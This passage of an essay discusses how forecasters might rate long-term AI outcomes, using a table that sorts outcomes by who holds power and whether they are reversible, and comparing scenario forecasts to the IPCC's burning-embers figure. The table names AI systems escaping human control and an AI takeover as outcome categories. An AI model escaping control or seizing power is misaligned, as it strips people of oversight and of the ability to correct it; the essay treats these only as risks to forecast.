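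| Many people and groups | A treaty with an expiry date | A constitution that nobody can amend |
| One person or a small group | A dictator with strong rivals | An immortal dictator with AI enforcers |
| AI systems outside human control | An escaped system that engineers can shut down | An AI takeover |
| Nobody | A collapse from which survivors can rebuild | Extinction |

*Beyond Existential Risk* names three things that AI might help make permanent: a world government, the legal rights of digital beings, and the ownership of resources in space. Each would involve laws and institutions that raters could examine, so each could have its own table. Raters who disagree about the value of digital minds could still agree on whether a constitution has an amendment clause. They could also rate these laws and institutions soon after they take effect, which partly answers the objection that nobody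 can rate the long-run future.

But these categories don't measure how bad an outcome is. According to the same article, a stable dictatorship could be anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wants. Permanence isn't always bad either, since a permanent ban on torturing digital minds would be a great achievement. The table is therefore a classification and not a severity scale. It becomes useful for comparing policies only when someone rates how good or bad each cell is, and people with different values may then reach different conclusions from the same forecast.

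Judging whether people can undo an outcome is also partly a forecast. People have often thought that an empire of their time would last forever. With advanced AI, people might make the opposite mistake and assume that a regime will fall because all the earlier ones did.

### No equivalent of warming

AI has no obvious equivalent of global warming, the axis that all five of the IPCC's columns share. The capability of AI systems is the most natural candidate, but harm doesn't necessarily rise with it. A more capable system could help somebody design a dangerous virus, and could also help others make a vaccine in a week. The share of government decisions that people hand to AI has the same problem, because the result depends on whether the systems are trustworthy.

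A panel could use a few named scenarios in place of an axis, as Soares did when he gave probabilities for his seven bins in each of four cases. It might assign probabilities to the tiers in four scenarios, in which either one company leads in AI or many compete, and reliable methods of controlling AI systems either exist or don't. People who disagree about which scenario is coming could then use the same four forecasts and weight them differently.

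Scenarios lack the intermediate values that an axis provides. A reader of the burning embers figure can look up the risks at 1.7°C, but there is no value to look up halfway between one company and many. The choice of scenarios also affects what people think about. If all four assume that humans build superintelligent AI within twenty years, a policy to delay it will look pointless, however much good the delay might do.
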